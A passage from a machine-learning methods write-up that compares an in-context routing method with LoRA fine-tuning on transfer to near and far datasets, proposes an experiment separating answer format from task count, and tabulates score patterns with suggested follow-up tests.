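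Familiar letters therefore seem more likely to have caused most of the gain on the far shifts, but the evidence is weak. The improvement is only about eleven items on COPA and five on CB. Adding CSQA and PIQA also added everyday knowledge and presumably more training data, which may have helped.

To separate the explanations, one would vary the number of tasks and the answer form independently:

| | Answers in words | Answers in letters |
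|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | AGNews, SST-2, TREC | The same three, with lettered options |
| Five tasks | The same three, plus two more with label words | The same five, with lettered options |

All four pools should have the same number of prompts and training questions, and the letter for each label should vary from item to item. CB and CREAK can then serve as test sets in both forms. If letters matter most, three tasks with letters will help on the letter versions about as much as five do, and five tasks with words will not. If generality matters most, five tasks will beat three in both forms, even when the test form differs from the training form. Each pool should be tested with several choices of tasks, because one lucky addition could look like a benefit of having more tasks. Each also needs several training runs, because the router evidently sometimes fails to train well.

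Neither addition in this design involves everyday knowledge. Adding CSQA and PIQA, with lettered options, to the five lettered tasks in place of two others would show whether everyday knowledge contributes anything further.

### Comparison with LoRA

LoRA shows what ordinary fine-tuning on the fitting tasks achieves. Li and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not on Llama 2, so it can't go in the table of ablations. These are the gains over zero-shot:

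| Model | Method | Fitting | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | +14.7 | +11.4 | −0.6 |
| | ICR | +12.7 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | +10.6 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| | ICR | +9.8 | +3.7 | +2.3 |

LoRA does better than ICR on the fitting tasks, about equally well on the near ones and worse on the far ones. The overall average doesn't show these differences, because the two methods are almost tied over all twelve datasets, at 80.1% and 80.2% on Qwen. ICR's lead on the far tasks is small, but it appears on all four datasets with both models.

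The comparison between LoRA and ICR was uneven. Li and colleagues gave LoRA only as many examples as a few-shot prompt contains, which comes to about 95 if they used one prompt's worth per task, while ICR's router had 25,000 labelled questions. They also restricted LoRA to the output layer, although it still had two to three times as many trainable parameters as ICR. With more data, LoRA might catch up on the far tasks, or it might fit its training tasks more closely and fall further behind.

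Other results don't settle which is more likely. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares LoRA with steering on TruthfulQA, using small training sets and Llama 3.1 8B. LoRA was less effective at every training set size, and it damaged the model's other abilities more as the number of examples grew. LoRA can also do harm without any distribution shift. When Woo and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.2 3B on CREAK itself, the model's score on that dataset fell from 79.2% to 73.0%. The 3.2 points that LoRA lost on CREAK with Qwen may therefore have little to do with distance.

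### From a pattern to the next test

A pattern of scores narrows down the explanations but rarely leaves just one. For example, a weak far score may reflect the test set more than the vector, as Nguyen and colleagues found for chain-of-thought cues. It may also reflect an ability that the model lacks. The table applies only if the differences are larger than the sampling error.

| Fitting | Near | Far | Possible explanations | Next test |
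|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | Any | Any | Failed training; wrong layer or strength | Repeat the fitting before testing transfer |
| Gain | No gain | No gain | The method learned only the fitting tasks; the test sets leave no room to improve | Fit on one near task and test on it |
| Gain | Gain | No gain | The effect depends on the old judgement or answer form; the model lacks the ability | Change one thing at a time; try demonstrations from the far task |
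| Gain | Gain | Loss | The push is too strong; it favours the wrong label | Lower the strength; count the answers by label |
| Gain | No gain | Gain | The far sets have a familiar format; the near sets are too easy | Regroup the datasets by answer form |
| Gain | Gain | Gain | A shared direction; familiar formats; a lucky label preference | Reassign the letters; leave out the most similar fitting task |
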